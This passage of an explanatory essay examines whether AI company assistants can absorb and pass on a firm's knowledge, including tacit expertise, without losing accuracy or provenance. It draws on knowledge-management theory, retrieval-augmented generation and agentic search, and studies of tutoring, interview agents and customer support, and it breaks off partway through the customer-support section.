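# Whether AI tools can absorb and share a firm's knowledge without losing accuracy or provenance

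## What a firm knows and how an AI tool takes it in

A company assistant is an AI tool that answers employees' questions from the firm's knowledge base, meaning its own documents and messages. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot both offer one. An employee types a question in ordinary language, the software searches the files and conversations the employee has permission to open, and a language model writes the reply. Long before language models, firms used manuals, shared drives, intranets and directories of in-house experts for the same purpose. Knowledge management, the academic field that studies these efforts, provides most of the terms used to judge the new tools.

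Organisational knowledge is what a firm's people, documents and routines together hold that bears on its work. Alavi and Leidner (2001) helped to settle this sense of the term in *Knowledge Management and Knowledge Management Systems*, a review of the field. Because people hold so much of this knowledge, a firm can lose it suddenly when they leave. Alavi and Leidner cite a 1998 survey of European firms by the accountants KPMG, in which almost half had suffered a significant setback from losing key staff and 13% had lost income because a single employee left.

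Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has put into words, figures or code, such as the owner's manual for an electronic product. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but has not stated and may be unable to state. Alavi and Leidner, who take the distinction from the management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, give two examples of tacit knowledge: knowing whether a particular customer responds to flattery or to a hard sell, and the skill of a surgeon. A salesperson could probably write down what works on a customer in one line, but no surgeon could convey their skill in writing. Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge can be made explicit.

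Alavi and Leidner also define knowledge more strictly, as information that an individual has processed in the mind. By that definition, a company assistant and a manual hold only information, though they themselves write of a manual containing knowledge. The choice of word matters little, but the strict definition does bring out that readers need enough shared background to interpret a text. An expenses policy that allows "reasonable" costs means little to a new recruit who hasn't seen what the finance department approves. Alavi and Leidner also warn that people tend to treat knowledge as legitimate because somebody recorded it, and may prefer it to unwritten knowledge that contradicts it.

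### Four processes

Alavi and Leidner divide a firm's handling of knowledge into creation, storage and retrieval, transfer, and application. These processes do not follow a fixed sequence. For example, an employee can have an idea and apply it without recording it or telling anyone.

Creation means developing new knowledge or replacing old. Tacit knowledge can pass directly from one person to another, as when an apprentice works beside a master. A reader can absorb a manual until its contents become skill. Externalisation turns tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, as when a team writes up the lessons of a project. Finally, people combine existing documents into new ones, such as a literature survey. Language models do this kind of creation most readily.

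Storage and retrieval keep a firm's knowledge available for later use. That knowledge includes archives, databases, written procedures and what staff remember. Alavi and Leidner distinguish general, explicit records from the memory of particular circumstances, such as why a committee made a decision and what came of it. They regard this memory as critical for interpreting the records, which is a problem for any tool that can search only the records.

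Transfer brings knowledge to where someone can use it. Talking over coffee does this well for a few people, but the message may lose accuracy as it passes from person to person, and listeners filter what they hear through their own frame of reference. A document store reaches far more people, but it works better for knowledge that applies in many settings than for knowledge tied to one.

A firm gains from the other three only through application. Specialists often write directives, which are rules that non-specialists can follow without understanding the reasons behind them. Alavi and Leidner saw two dangers in building such rules into software. People may keep applying a rule after it has stopped being useful, and a firm with many rules has trouble telling which one applies to a given case.

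Alavi, Leidner and Mousavi (2024), in *A Knowledge Management Perspective of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, revisited the same processes in light of language models. They expect these models to speed up access to large stores of knowledge and improve training and productivity. They also expect colleagues to talk to each other less, which could marginalise junior staff. Their other concerns include how to balance people's tacit knowledge against explicit knowledge generated by AI, leaks of sensitive information, misapplied knowledge and too much reliance on AI. The editorial does not measure any of these concerns.

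### Three ways in

Suppose a firm's 2024 travel policy sets a hotel limit of £180 a night. A 2026 amendment raises it to £210, and a message in a chat channel allows £250 for one client. An employee asks the company assistant what the hotel limit is.

All three figures are already written down, so tacit knowledge poses little difficulty here. But no single document contains the full answer, which is £210, or £250 if the trip is for that client and the writer of the message had the authority to allow that amount. The answer the employee sees depends partly on how the three texts reached the model.

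A firm's documents might reach an AI tool through training. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how probable each next piece of text is, given the text so far. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the internet, as Georgia Tech's *How to Train Generative AI Using Your Company's Data* notes in its introduction to an article by Maryam Alavi and Thomas Davenport. A firm can continue this training on its own documents, a process engineers call fine-tuning. At each step, the software compares the model's prediction with the words that follow in the firm's text and shifts the weights slightly to make those words more probable.

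After enough of this training, the model may well answer "£210". But no single weight holds the amendment, and nothing in the output identifies it as the source. If the training texts also included the 2024 policy, both documents changed the same weights, and the model may give either figure. Removing a figure takes further training. The weights also carry no access permissions, so the model could reveal a salary list from the training texts to anyone who uses it.

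Connecting files to a company assistant does not normally train its model. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* states that OpenAI does not train its models on data from business, enterprise and education accounts by default. An employee who types the new hotel limit into such an account therefore does not change the model.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. The documents stay in their files, and when someone asks a question, the software looks up passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the question. If somebody edits a policy in the morning, the answer can change that afternoon. The system can also, at least in principle, show where a figure came from.

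The third route is to give the model the text directly. An employee pastes in the policy or attaches the file, or an administrator writes standing instructions that are sent with every question. The tool doesn't need to search for this text, so it can't fail to find it, provided the text fits within the context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at once. However, the person supplying the text may choose the wrong version, and someone who pastes in the 2024 policy will get £180 as the answer.

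Saved memory, which consists of notes that the product stores and inserts into later conversations, belongs to this route too. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep from its use of past chats, which does not preserve every detail. Microsoft's Copilot makes a similar distinction. In an example from *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026), a user asks Copilot to remember a dislike of responses in the "passive tense", and Copilot saves a note that the user prefers the active voice. This is a fair paraphrase, but similar rewording of a remark that £250 is fine for one client could omit which client it applied to. Such notes also tend to stay with one user. OpenAI ties each memory in ChatGPT Business to one account, and a user cannot transfer it to a colleague in the same firm.

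### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

Most company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds relevant passages and the language model then writes an answer from them.

The software first splits each document into passages, or chunks, often of a few hundred words. A long travel policy becomes dozens of chunks, and the one with the £180 limit may not include the title page with the year 2024 on it. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft engineers, lists this loss of headings and document boundaries among the main limitations of ordinary RAG.

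The tool then indexes the passages. One kind of index lists the passages that contain each word. Another uses a separate model to convert each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Accommodation allowance" and "hotel limit" therefore have similar embeddings, although they share no words. According to Microsoft's documentation, the index behind Copilot combines this search by meaning with the older matching of exact terms.

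When the employee asks the question, the software converts it into an embedding as well and compares it with those of the passages. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, where $q$ stands for the question and $d$ for a passage:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the two are. The policy and the amendment will both score well because both are about hotel limits, but the formula doesn't account for the fact that one replaced the other. The chat message may score poorly if it reads "250 is ok for them, as agreed", since that mentions neither hotels nor limits.

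A ranking step then reorders the candidates, often with a slower, more accurate model, and can take account of dates or file types. Only the top few go to the model that writes the answer. This cut matters because in a one-pass system that model works only from those candidates and cannot retrieve more.

The software combines the instructions, the question and the chosen passages into one text, and the language model continues it with an answer. The passages make some answers much more probable than others but don't rule out the rest. What the model learned in training still affects the output, so a sentence in the answer may have no basis in any passage.

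The last step is citation. In a typical design, the software labels each passage and instructs the model to put that label beside any claim that draws on the passage. The label then appears on screen as a link. The model generates the citation just as it generates the rest of the answer, so the citation can be wrong even when the claim is right.

### Agents that search repeatedly

In newer systems the model can search more than once. Suresh and colleagues built one on top of an existing company search engine by giving a language model a small set of tools. At each turn the model either calls a tool or gives a final answer. A search call can include up to five phrasings of the question and returns up to ten short extracts for each, with titles and file types. Another tool finds particular words in a document, and a third opens the document, up to 1,800 lines at a time. After fifteen rounds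 the software forces an answer. In the hotel case, a first search might return only the 2024 policy. The model could then search for later amendments, whereas a one-pass system would answer "£180" without searching again.

Suresh and colleagues found a large gain in their tests, though the headline figure overstates it. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions require finding the right long web pages, they measured what share of the relevant pages the top-ranked result covered. A single search scored 8.4%, while an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, scored 49.6% with the same search engine. But they acknowledge that their search engine gives up quality for speed and scale, and the best embedding model they compared scored 27.8% in a single pass. That is a fairer baseline, and the agent's improvement over it is still considerable. The agent used 2.6 times as many tokens (the word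 fragments in which models process text) as the single search.

The agents did worst on questions with many relevant documents, although a measure that counts only the top result necessarily understates what they found on those questions. In long searches, when the accumulated text reaches 128,000 tokens, the software makes the model summarise its findings and list the sources worth keeping, then deletes the contents of the others. If the model leaves an amendment off the list, it no longer has the amendment's text to work from.

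In trials before release, the team also sent simple questions to ordinary one-pass RAG, for speed, and reserved the agent for complex ones. A router that classified questions by their wording would probably treat "What is the hotel limit?" as simple and send it to RAG, which is more likely than the agent to miss the amendment.

### What the current products do

OpenAI launched its company-data feature for ChatGPT in October 2025. Its announcement, *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, described a model that runs several searches, ranks sources by recency and quality, and points out differing views where colleagues have not reached a decision. That is close to what the hotel question calls for. It also promised clear citations in every response. The feature is now a plugin called Company Knowledge, and on the current help page OpenAI is more guarded, advising users to open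 and check source links when an answer includes them. The plugin retrieves only what the user can already open in the connected service.

Where AI tools search has also changed. Some connections used to copy a firm's files into an index in advance. OpenAI, in guidance written for school districts, described this as faster and more specific than querying the outside service when a user asks a question. In October 2026, however, the company retired the copies that administrators managed and directed firms to live connections for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. A live connection avoids the risk of answering from an outdated copy, but the original document may still be outdated.

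Since September 2026, employees of firms with ChatGPT Enterprise have also been able to ask @ChatGPT questions inside Slack and Teams, where everyone in a shared conversation sees the reply. The information it can reach there depends on which accounts an administrator has connected. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that some connected apps let ChatGPT create or update information as well as read it.

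Microsoft, by contrast, already stores the documents. Spataro (2026) reports in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), with 90 billion emails and 10 billion new files arriving every week. The current Copilot combines a chat for quick questions with Cowork, which handles longer jobs, and runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A layer called Work IQ connects the models to a firm's data. According to Patton, it combines the index of meanings, the memory notes and tools for searching, opening and finding that are much like those in the *AgenticRAG* paper. Firms can add data from other companies' software by copying it into the index. Microsoft has also previewed connectors that read such data live, without using the index.

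### What "without loss" requires

Every summary leaves something out, so a literal standard of no loss is impossible to meet. A workable standard is that an employee who relies on the assistant should end up as well placed as one who had found and understood the right sources.

An AI tool first has to take in the firm's knowledge. In the hotel case, this includes the chat message as well as the two formal documents, and in harder cases it includes know-how that nobody has written down. The tool then has to pass the knowledge on in a form other people can use. An employee cannot use the figure "£250" without knowing which client it applies to.

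An AI tool's answers have to be accurate, meaning true and current. Accuracy differs from groundedness, which is whether the source documents support the claims in an answer. For example, "The limit is £180" is fully grounded in the 2024 policy but wrong. The two are confused in much of the advertising for company assistants, because a system can check an answer against a document far more easily than against the facts.

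The answer also has to stay traceable, so that a reader can get from the figure to the exact passage that supports it. For the £250 exception, the employee also needs its provenance, the record of where a piece of knowledge came from, who made it and how it has changed since. The exception is much more reliable if the finance director wrote the message than if a colleague was guessing.

The sources must also remain intact. An assistant that can edit files might drop a condition while tidying the amendment, or save its own mistaken answer as a new page in the knowledge base, where the next search will find it.

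Some errors will get through all of this, and people have to catch them. Alavi and Leidner asked in 2001 how a group that receives another group's records should validate them and decide whether to apply them. The employee who sees "£180" on the screen has to make the same judgement about a fluent answer that may include a link, with little time before booking a hotel.

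## Whether AI tools can capture unwritten expertise

Many researchers doubt that an AI tool can absorb any tacit knowledge. They argue that experts know more than they can tell, and that a language model learns only from what people have recorded. If both claims are true, a company assistant will miss the most important part of an expert's knowledge, however many files a firm connects to it.

The first premise comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, explains the idea with Polanyi's example of a cyclist. A rider stays upright by steering through a series of slight curves. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature $\kappa$ of each one is inversely proportional to the square of the speed $v$:

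$$\kappa\propto\frac{1}{v^{2}}$$

To correct the same tilt at half the speed, a cyclist has to steer a curve four times as tight. Few cyclists know this rule, and it would hardly help a beginner, because balance also depends on many things the rule omits, and a rule guides a skilled action only once a person has absorbed it well enough to stop thinking about it.

Polanyi attributed the difficulty to attention. Someone hammering a nail watches the nail and feels the hammer in their palm only as a means of hitting the nail. He called their awareness of the nail focal and their awareness of the hammer subsidiary, and held that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A pianist who starts to think about finger movements plays clumsily. An interviewer who asks experts to explain a skill is asking them to focus on details they are normally aware of only in the background.

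Tsoukas concludes that people need tacit knowledge to apply any explicit knowledge, including written rules. To use a map, for example, a traveller has to work out where they are on it and match its symbols to the streets around them, and no map contains instructions for doing all of that.

### Nonaka's four conversions

Nonaka was more hopeful. His SECI model is the source of the four ways of creating knowledge that Alavi and Leidner list: socialisation (from person to person), externalisation, combination and internalisation (from text to skill).

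Sumbal and Amber (2025), in *ChatGPT*, propose that firms use ChatGPT for all four processes. To support the proposal, they held informal discussions with fourteen people in an engineering department at a Hong Kong university, and one group discussion with five. They asked one question, or two closely linked questions, about each process.

| Process | Proposed role for ChatGPT | What the researchers asked users |
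|---|---|---|
| Socialisation | Host discussions and support new staff | Does it feel like interacting with a human? |
| Externalisation | Record and organise what employees say | Does your dialogue help it learn, and does it keep a log? |
| Combination | Merge and update documents and databases | Are you satisfied with the relevance of its answers? |
| Internalisation | Train staff and let them practise | Can it understand your emotions? |

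Most of the answers were favourable, but none of the questions could establish whether one person's know-how had reached anyone else. Sumbal and Amber also assume that ChatGPT keeps learning from employees' conversations, but OpenAI does not by default train its models on data from business accounts. One respondent similarly doubted that ChatGPT could learn anything new unless the user actively taught it.

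Tsoukas objects to the SECI model itself. In his view, Nonaka and his co-author Hirotaka Takeuchi treat tacit knowledge as explicit knowledge that nobody has written down yet. He argues that people can only display tacit knowledge in what they do and cannot convert it into explicit knowledge. Talking about a skill can still be useful, because a colleague's remark can draw attention to a feature of the work that a practitioner had never noticed, and the practitioner may then work differently. But the conversation produces new knowledge, and the old skill remains as tacit as before.

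*Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion* (Nonaka and von Krogh, 2009) recounts how engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita could not get a prototype bread machine to knead dough properly. One engineer, Tanaka, worked alongside a hotel's master baker and described the kneading movement as a "twisting stretch", which the team then built a machine to imitate. Nonaka had presented this as externalisation, the conversion of tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Two critics, Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins, replied that the baker's tacit knowledge was in neither the phrase nor the machine. They have a point, since nobody could learn to knead from two words, but the engineers still got what they needed from the baker without becoming bakers.

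Nonaka and von Krogh answer that knowledge lies on a continuum from tacit to explicit. They write that people can become conscious of what lies towards the explicit end, but not of most details of individual skills. They therefore concede much of Tsoukas's argument, and their answer does not establish how much of a given job lies near the explicit end.

Bratianu and Bejinaru argue in *Artificial Knowledge and its Challenges for Knowledge Management Systems* that AI can contribute only to combination, because tacit knowledge comes from bodily experience and a language model merely applies syntactic rules to text. They offer no experiment, though researchers can test the claim, at least for externalisation.

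### Learning from what experts do

The second premise, that a model learns only from records, is broadly true of a company assistant. But the argument holds only if those records contain just what experts could put into words, and they usually contain more. Firms keep experts' replies to customers, corrections to drafts and decisions on past cases. These can reveal patterns that the experts can't explain, just as a cyclist who can't state the rule for balance leaves a track on a wet road whose curves somebody else could measure.

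Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutoring. They used 700 real conversations with children in the first to fifth grades, which Wang and colleagues had collected. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and is paired with the reply a novice tutor gave and the reply an expert teacher later said they would have given. In one example, a child says that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, has ten left. The novice calls this a good try and awards a point. The expert also praises the attempt, but then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

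Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis, a method for drawing out the steps in an expert's thinking. The interviews produced a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues treat this framework as the best account the experts could give of their own knowledge.

They then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 of the conversations, as many as it could process at once. They instructed it to compare the novice and expert replies and extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. It produced eight steps, which tell the tutor to:

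1. identify the mistake;
2. acknowledge the student's effort;
3. clarify the concept;
4. ask probing questions;
5. give a corrective example;
6. encourage another attempt;
7. check understanding;
8. end with encouragement.

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write one guide without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but limited to three steps.

Next they recruited 500 Americans online who had never tutored maths, and analysed the replies of the 456 who followed the instructions and passed an attention check. Four groups received one guide each and the fifth received none. Everyone saw three worked examples and then wrote replies to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The researchers averaged the two scores and subtracted this average from the expert's score for the same conversation.

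| Guidance given to novices | Expert's score minus novice's |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, eight steps | −0.09 |

The eight-step guide reduced the gap by a statistically significant 0.517 points compared with the interview framework. The remaining gap was slightly negative, meaning that these novices scored higher than the experts, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.6, so they may still have been somewhat worse.

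The guide that GPT-4o wrote without the conversations did no better than the framework from the interviews. So the eight-step guide's advantage came from something in the experts' replies, or in how they differed from the novices' replies, that GPT-4o did not supply from its general training. The experts did not have to explain anything for this to work, which counts against Bratianu and Bejinaru's claim that AI can play no part in externalisation, at least if externalisation means producing explicit guidance that helps a novice.

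Cho and colleagues also varied the number of conversations behind each guide. When GPT-4o wrote replies using guides based on only one to three conversations, the results were unstable. Quality levelled off once the guides were based on enough conversations. The researchers take this as evidence that the model learned decision patterns rather than simply copying the experts' style. This is weak evidence, because a copied style would probably also become steadier with more examples.

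### What the novices gained

Almost all of the measurable gain was in caring. The eight-step guide reduced the gap in caring by 0.818 points compared with the interview framework, while the difference in usefulness was not significant. The gain in caring probably came from the guide's second step, which tells the tutor to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. About 60% of the replies from the group using this guide opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% among novices who used the guide written without conversations.

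Encouragement may well help a seven-year-old, but it is hard to regard it as something experts know and cannot tell, because the interview framework lists "Encourage the student" as a strategy and "Motivate the student" as an intention. The framework is mostly a list of labels. It names errors such as "careless" and "right-idea" without saying which strategy suits which error, whereas the eight-step guide gives instructions that a novice can follow at once. The experiment therefore can't show whether the experts failed to articulate their knowledge or the interviewers wrote it up in a form that novices found hard to use. Rewriting the framework as instructions would have made the comparison fairer.

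Some evidence suggests that the guide also contains knowledge about teaching maths. In a separate study, GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, and Cho and colleagues compared the inferred guidance with general tips for tutors and teachers from two American institutions, Georgia Highlands College and the University of Michigan. The general tips did about as well overall, but replies based on the inferred guidance scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher for usefulness. The general tips offset this mainly by scoring higher for caring. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with human novices.

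GPT-4o wrote the guides and marked the replies. As a check, eight students who averaged nearly three years of maths tutoring experience rated 40 replies without knowing where they came from. The rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's (1 means an identical ordering) was 0.71 overall. It was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, the quality most directly related to learning.

The study where GPT-4o wrote the replies gives more reason to doubt the scale, because the experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote without guidance. Either GPT-4o was already as good as an expert at this task, or the scores miss much of what makes an expert better. Nobody can tell which from these data, because no child saw the new replies and the researchers had no measure of what children learned.

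The replications give mixed support. Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, re-scored the replies in both studies and gave similar results. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each repeated the study without human novices, writing the guidance, then writing and scoring the replies. With both models, the guidance inferred from conversations again beat the interview framework. However, the three kinds of guidance that each model wrote did not differ significantly, so the experts' conversations made no clear contribution. Replies based on guidance from Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, scored below those based on the interview framework.

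The two newer Claude models may already have had enough knowledge of tutoring. They may also have been trained on the material, since their training data extend into 2025 and Wang and colleagues published their work in October 2023, just after GPT-4o's data end. Today's models are stronger still and would probably infer better rules, but they also start with more general knowledge about teaching. A better test for a firm would use expertise that nobody has published, such as how to run a machine that exists in only one factory.

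Maths tutoring is also a favourable case because a tutor who works in a chat window does the whole job in text, which leaves a more complete record than a baker's work does. Cho and colleagues suggest that firms could use logs of client meetings and chats from customer support, where a field study has followed staff working with an AI tool. They acknowledge that sales, negotiation and creative work may be harder, and that they measured only the effects of a brief exercise.

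### Asking the people who know

Some unwritten knowledge is easy to state, but nobody has asked for it. In the hotel example, the colleague who allowed £250 for one client could explain in a sentence who agreed to it and why. A tool that interviews employees might collect a lot of this kind of knowledge.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built such an interviewer and tested it on simulated companies. A language model first wrote a description of an imaginary data table, including the meaning of each column. Software then spread these facts through a company of 20, 75 or 200 simulated employees, much as an infection spreads. One employee started with all the facts, and each employee became less likely to pass on a fact over time.

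The interviewer, an agent running on GPT-4o mini, began with a random employee at the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer, the agent revised its description of the table, scored it from 0 to 10, listed the gaps, and either asked another question or moved on. If an employee mentioned a colleague who might know more, the agent went to that colleague next.

Zuin and colleagues report that the agent achieved "full-knowledge recall" in 820 of 864 runs, or 94.9%. The measure is much less demanding than its name suggests, because a run counts as a success if the final description mentions every column, and the agent already has the table's name and columns when it starts. The other scores better reflect what it learned. A language model compared the descriptions with the originals and gave them an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent also tended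 to overrate its own drafts, and its average score fell from 7.4 to 6.7 when it could see the original description.

A more useful finding is that the description was about as faithful whether or not the agent reached the one employee who knew everything. The agent could often piece the facts together from people who each knew some of them. That would help a firm where nobody is sure whom to ask, provided real employees answered the same way.

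AI tools may not be able to capture unwritten expertise. In Zuin and colleagues' experiment, each simulated employee was a language model with the relevant facts written into its instructions, so all the "tacit" knowledge began as text. No simulated employee had a skill it could not describe or anything to lose by sharing what it knew. One of Sumbal and Amber's respondents complained that colleagues who are also competitors give only hints, and an interviewing agent would face the same problem. Zuin and colleagues have begun to use their agent with real employees at Kunumi, the Brazilian company where they work. They report that early results indicate better documentation, but give no figures.

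### Where a rule stops applying

Even willing employees, when asked how they do a job, tend to describe what normally works and leave out the exceptions they know. Written procedures leave them out too. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that this omission is a common cause of errors when firms give such procedures to AI systems.

In the main example, a customer support policy tells agents to acknowledge an upset customer's feelings before discussing a solution. This often works when the customer has not yet said what they want. But one customer keeps asking for the amount of a refund and grows angrier as the agent keeps offering sympathy instead of the figure, which experienced staff would have given.

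Li and Zhao propose a method called O-I-B-A-R, for OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT, to record such limits:

- **OPEN** states a judgement that could turn out to be wrong, here that sympathy should come first when a customer disputes a price or refund.
- **IS** gives a condition under which it holds.
- **BUT** gives a real case in which it failed.
- **ACTION** is what the agent does in the next case.
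- **RESULT** is what happens.

Between BUT and ACTION, staff compare the success with the failure and look for the one factor that changed, which in this example is what the customer needs. The AI system then has to determine whether the customer wants to be heard or wants a figure before it acts. If it can't tell, that is a specific reason to hand the case to a person, which is clearer than an instruction to escalate "complex cases". If the customer rejects the refund because others received more, staff have found that the rule omitted fairness.

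The BUT has to describe an actual failure of the rule, such as the case of the angry customer, which reveals a factor the policy never mentioned. Saying that the rule doesn't apply when its condition is absent adds nothing. Li and Zhao acknowledge that much of this resembles older methods, including the incident-based interviews used in cognitive task analysis. They have not yet tested their method, but they propose hypotheses and a trial design. A current model might well give the refund figure without a special rule, because it is common knowledge that people are impatient with empty sympathy. The method looks more promising for exceptions peculiar to one firm, which general knowledge would not reveal.

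The problem also affects rules that a model infers from behaviour. GPT-4o's eight-step guide for tutors includes an instruction to acknowledge the student's effort but lists no exceptions, much like the customer-support policy. The model could hardly have found an exception in the data, because each conversation stops at the tutor's reply, before a child could show that the praise felt hollow. A firm that wants a model to infer the limits of a rule must also give it the outcomes, including the bad ones.

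Staff may be reluctant to record their failures. In a well-known ethnography that Li and Zhao cite, photocopier technicians told each other stories about difficult repairs that never reached the official manuals. A permanent record with a name and date is riskier than such a story for the person who made the mistake. Li and Zhao warn that employees may therefore hide or tidy up the failures that the firm most needs to know about.

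This can make a set of rules look more complete than it is. Suppose $T$ cases in a row reveal no new factor. If the cases are independent and come from a stable mix of work, Li and Zhao show that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the probability $p$ that a case reveals one satisfies

$$p\le 1-\delta^{1/T}$$

If 100 cases produce no reported failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. But this assumes that people report their failures. If they have stopped doing so, the lack of reports is very weak evidence that failures are rare.

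### Expert's knowledge or new conjecture

Cho and colleagues call the eight steps "LLM-externalized tacit knowledge", which implies that the model wrote down what was in the experts' minds. No expert stated these steps, and Cho and colleagues do not report asking any expert whether they were correct. The steps may be more like the formula for the cyclist's curves, which accurately describes what riders do but was not found in any rider's mind. The person who worked out that formula could understand it perfectly and still be unable to ride.

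Many different sets of steps could fit 320 tutoring replies, and no one can check them by measurement as they could a physics formula. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same instructions ten times, it produced broadly consistent guides that varied in wording, in the order of the steps and sometimes in the number of steps. The ten guides can't all be an exact record of how the experts think. The researchers chose one representative version for the novices.

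The scores also suggest that the inferred guidance is more than a record of the experts' knowledge. When GPT-4o followed it, its replies scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' own. If the guidance had reproduced only what the experts knew, the replies would probably have been about as good as theirs. The guidance may have led GPT-4o to do consistently what experts do only on good days, and the guided replies did vary less in quality. Or GPT-4o may have added ideas about good tutoring that didn't come from the experts, and then given high marks to replies that followed them.

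Tsoukas would expect this, because on his account the experts' skill stays in what they do, and the guide is a new statement that a novice has to learn to apply. In the cookie problem, "Provide a corrective example" is sound advice, but the tutor still has to think of having this child draw four cookies and rub out three. So Cho and colleagues' results are compatible with Tsoukas's objection, although the paper presents them as a way round the limits that Polanyi described. The results show that a model can turn records of skilled work into useful advice without an expert's explanation, and for many firms that would be enough.

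An inferred rule is therefore best treated as a conjecture about the expert's work. In line with this view, Li and Zhao suggest that AI propose counterexamples and questions while people remain responsible for the claims. They worry that a fluent model can invent a plausible rule that nobody can distinguish from what the organisation really knows. A firm can reduce that risk by labelling the rule as inferred and keeping it with the cases it came from, which would also help the firm credit the expert.

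Asking the expert to approve the rule is a sensible precaution, but a weak test. If Polanyi was right, experts are poor judges of how they work, and may accept a tidy account because it sounds like good practice. A better test would be to have the model predict what the expert will do in new cases, then compare its predictions with what the expert does. Cho and colleagues could have run this test on the 122 suitable conversations they held back, which included the experts' replies, but they compared how well the replies scored, not whether the guided model chose the same approach as the expert.

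## What changes when the tool passes knowledge to other employees

An employee who asks a colleague about hotel limits gets an answer and learns whom to ask next time. The colleague may also pass on a little skill by explaining how finance reads the policy. A company's AI assistant passes on answers easily, but it is less clear whether the people who use it get better at their jobs or learn which of their colleagues know what.

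An accurate answer can still mislead employees if it omits a condition. Suppose an employee is about to visit the client with the £250 exception and asks the assistant for the hotel limit, but doesn't mention the client because they don't know it matters. The assistant gives the general limit, £210. Someone in finance might have asked who the trip was for. An assistant could ask too, but probably only if its search had found the chat message about the exception. The condition can also be lost later, when someone forwards the answer. An employee who does name the client gets "£250" and sends the figure to the whole team, and next month somebody books a £250 room to visit a different client.

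A person also approved the exception. An employee who had asked that person would know who can approve the next one, which the figure alone doesn't show.

### A tool trained on the best agents' chats

The fullest evidence on sharing skills comes from customer support, where firms keep a written record of most of what an agent does. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses about a large firm's software. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of which agents spent diagnosing the problem.

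An outside company built the tool on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and fine-tuned it on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, including whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The developers gave extra weight to chats by top performers, who tend to ask more questions before they suggest a fix. They also trained the tool to favour replies that expressed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents.

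The tool showed agents suggested replies and links to the firm's documentation. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them. The tool suggested nothing on topics with too little training data.

The firm introduced it gradually, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Every agent first needed a three-hour training session, only two people taught these sessions, and the budget covered a limited number of users. Managers also avoided taking a whole team off its work at once. As a result, agents in the same team started in different months. On average 5% of a team had the tool in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. The researchers used these differences in timing to estimate

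$$y_{it}=\delta_t+\alpha_i+\beta\,AI_{it}+\gamma X_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of problems agent $i$ solved per hour in month $t$. The term $\delta_t$ covers whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, $\alpha_i$ is the agent's own usual level, $X_{it}$ is time in the job and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. $AI_{it}$ equals 1 once the agent has the tool, so $\beta$ is the change that came with it.

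| Measure | Average before | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of problems solved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80 | −0.12 (negligible) |

Managers decided which agents got the tool first and may have favoured their better ones. The equation accounts for lasting differences between agents. As a further check, the researchers replaced each agent's own starting date with the date the tool first reached the agent's team, and the estimated gain rose to 0.55 problems an hour. The firm had also run a small randomised pilot, with similar results. But the researchers didn't know which agents had been in its control group, so they had to use all the agents without the tool as the comparison.

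### Faster work or shared knowledge

The averages in the table could have come from a tool that only saved typing. Agents finished chats sooner and handled more of them at once, but they solved about the same share of problems and their customers were about as satisfied.

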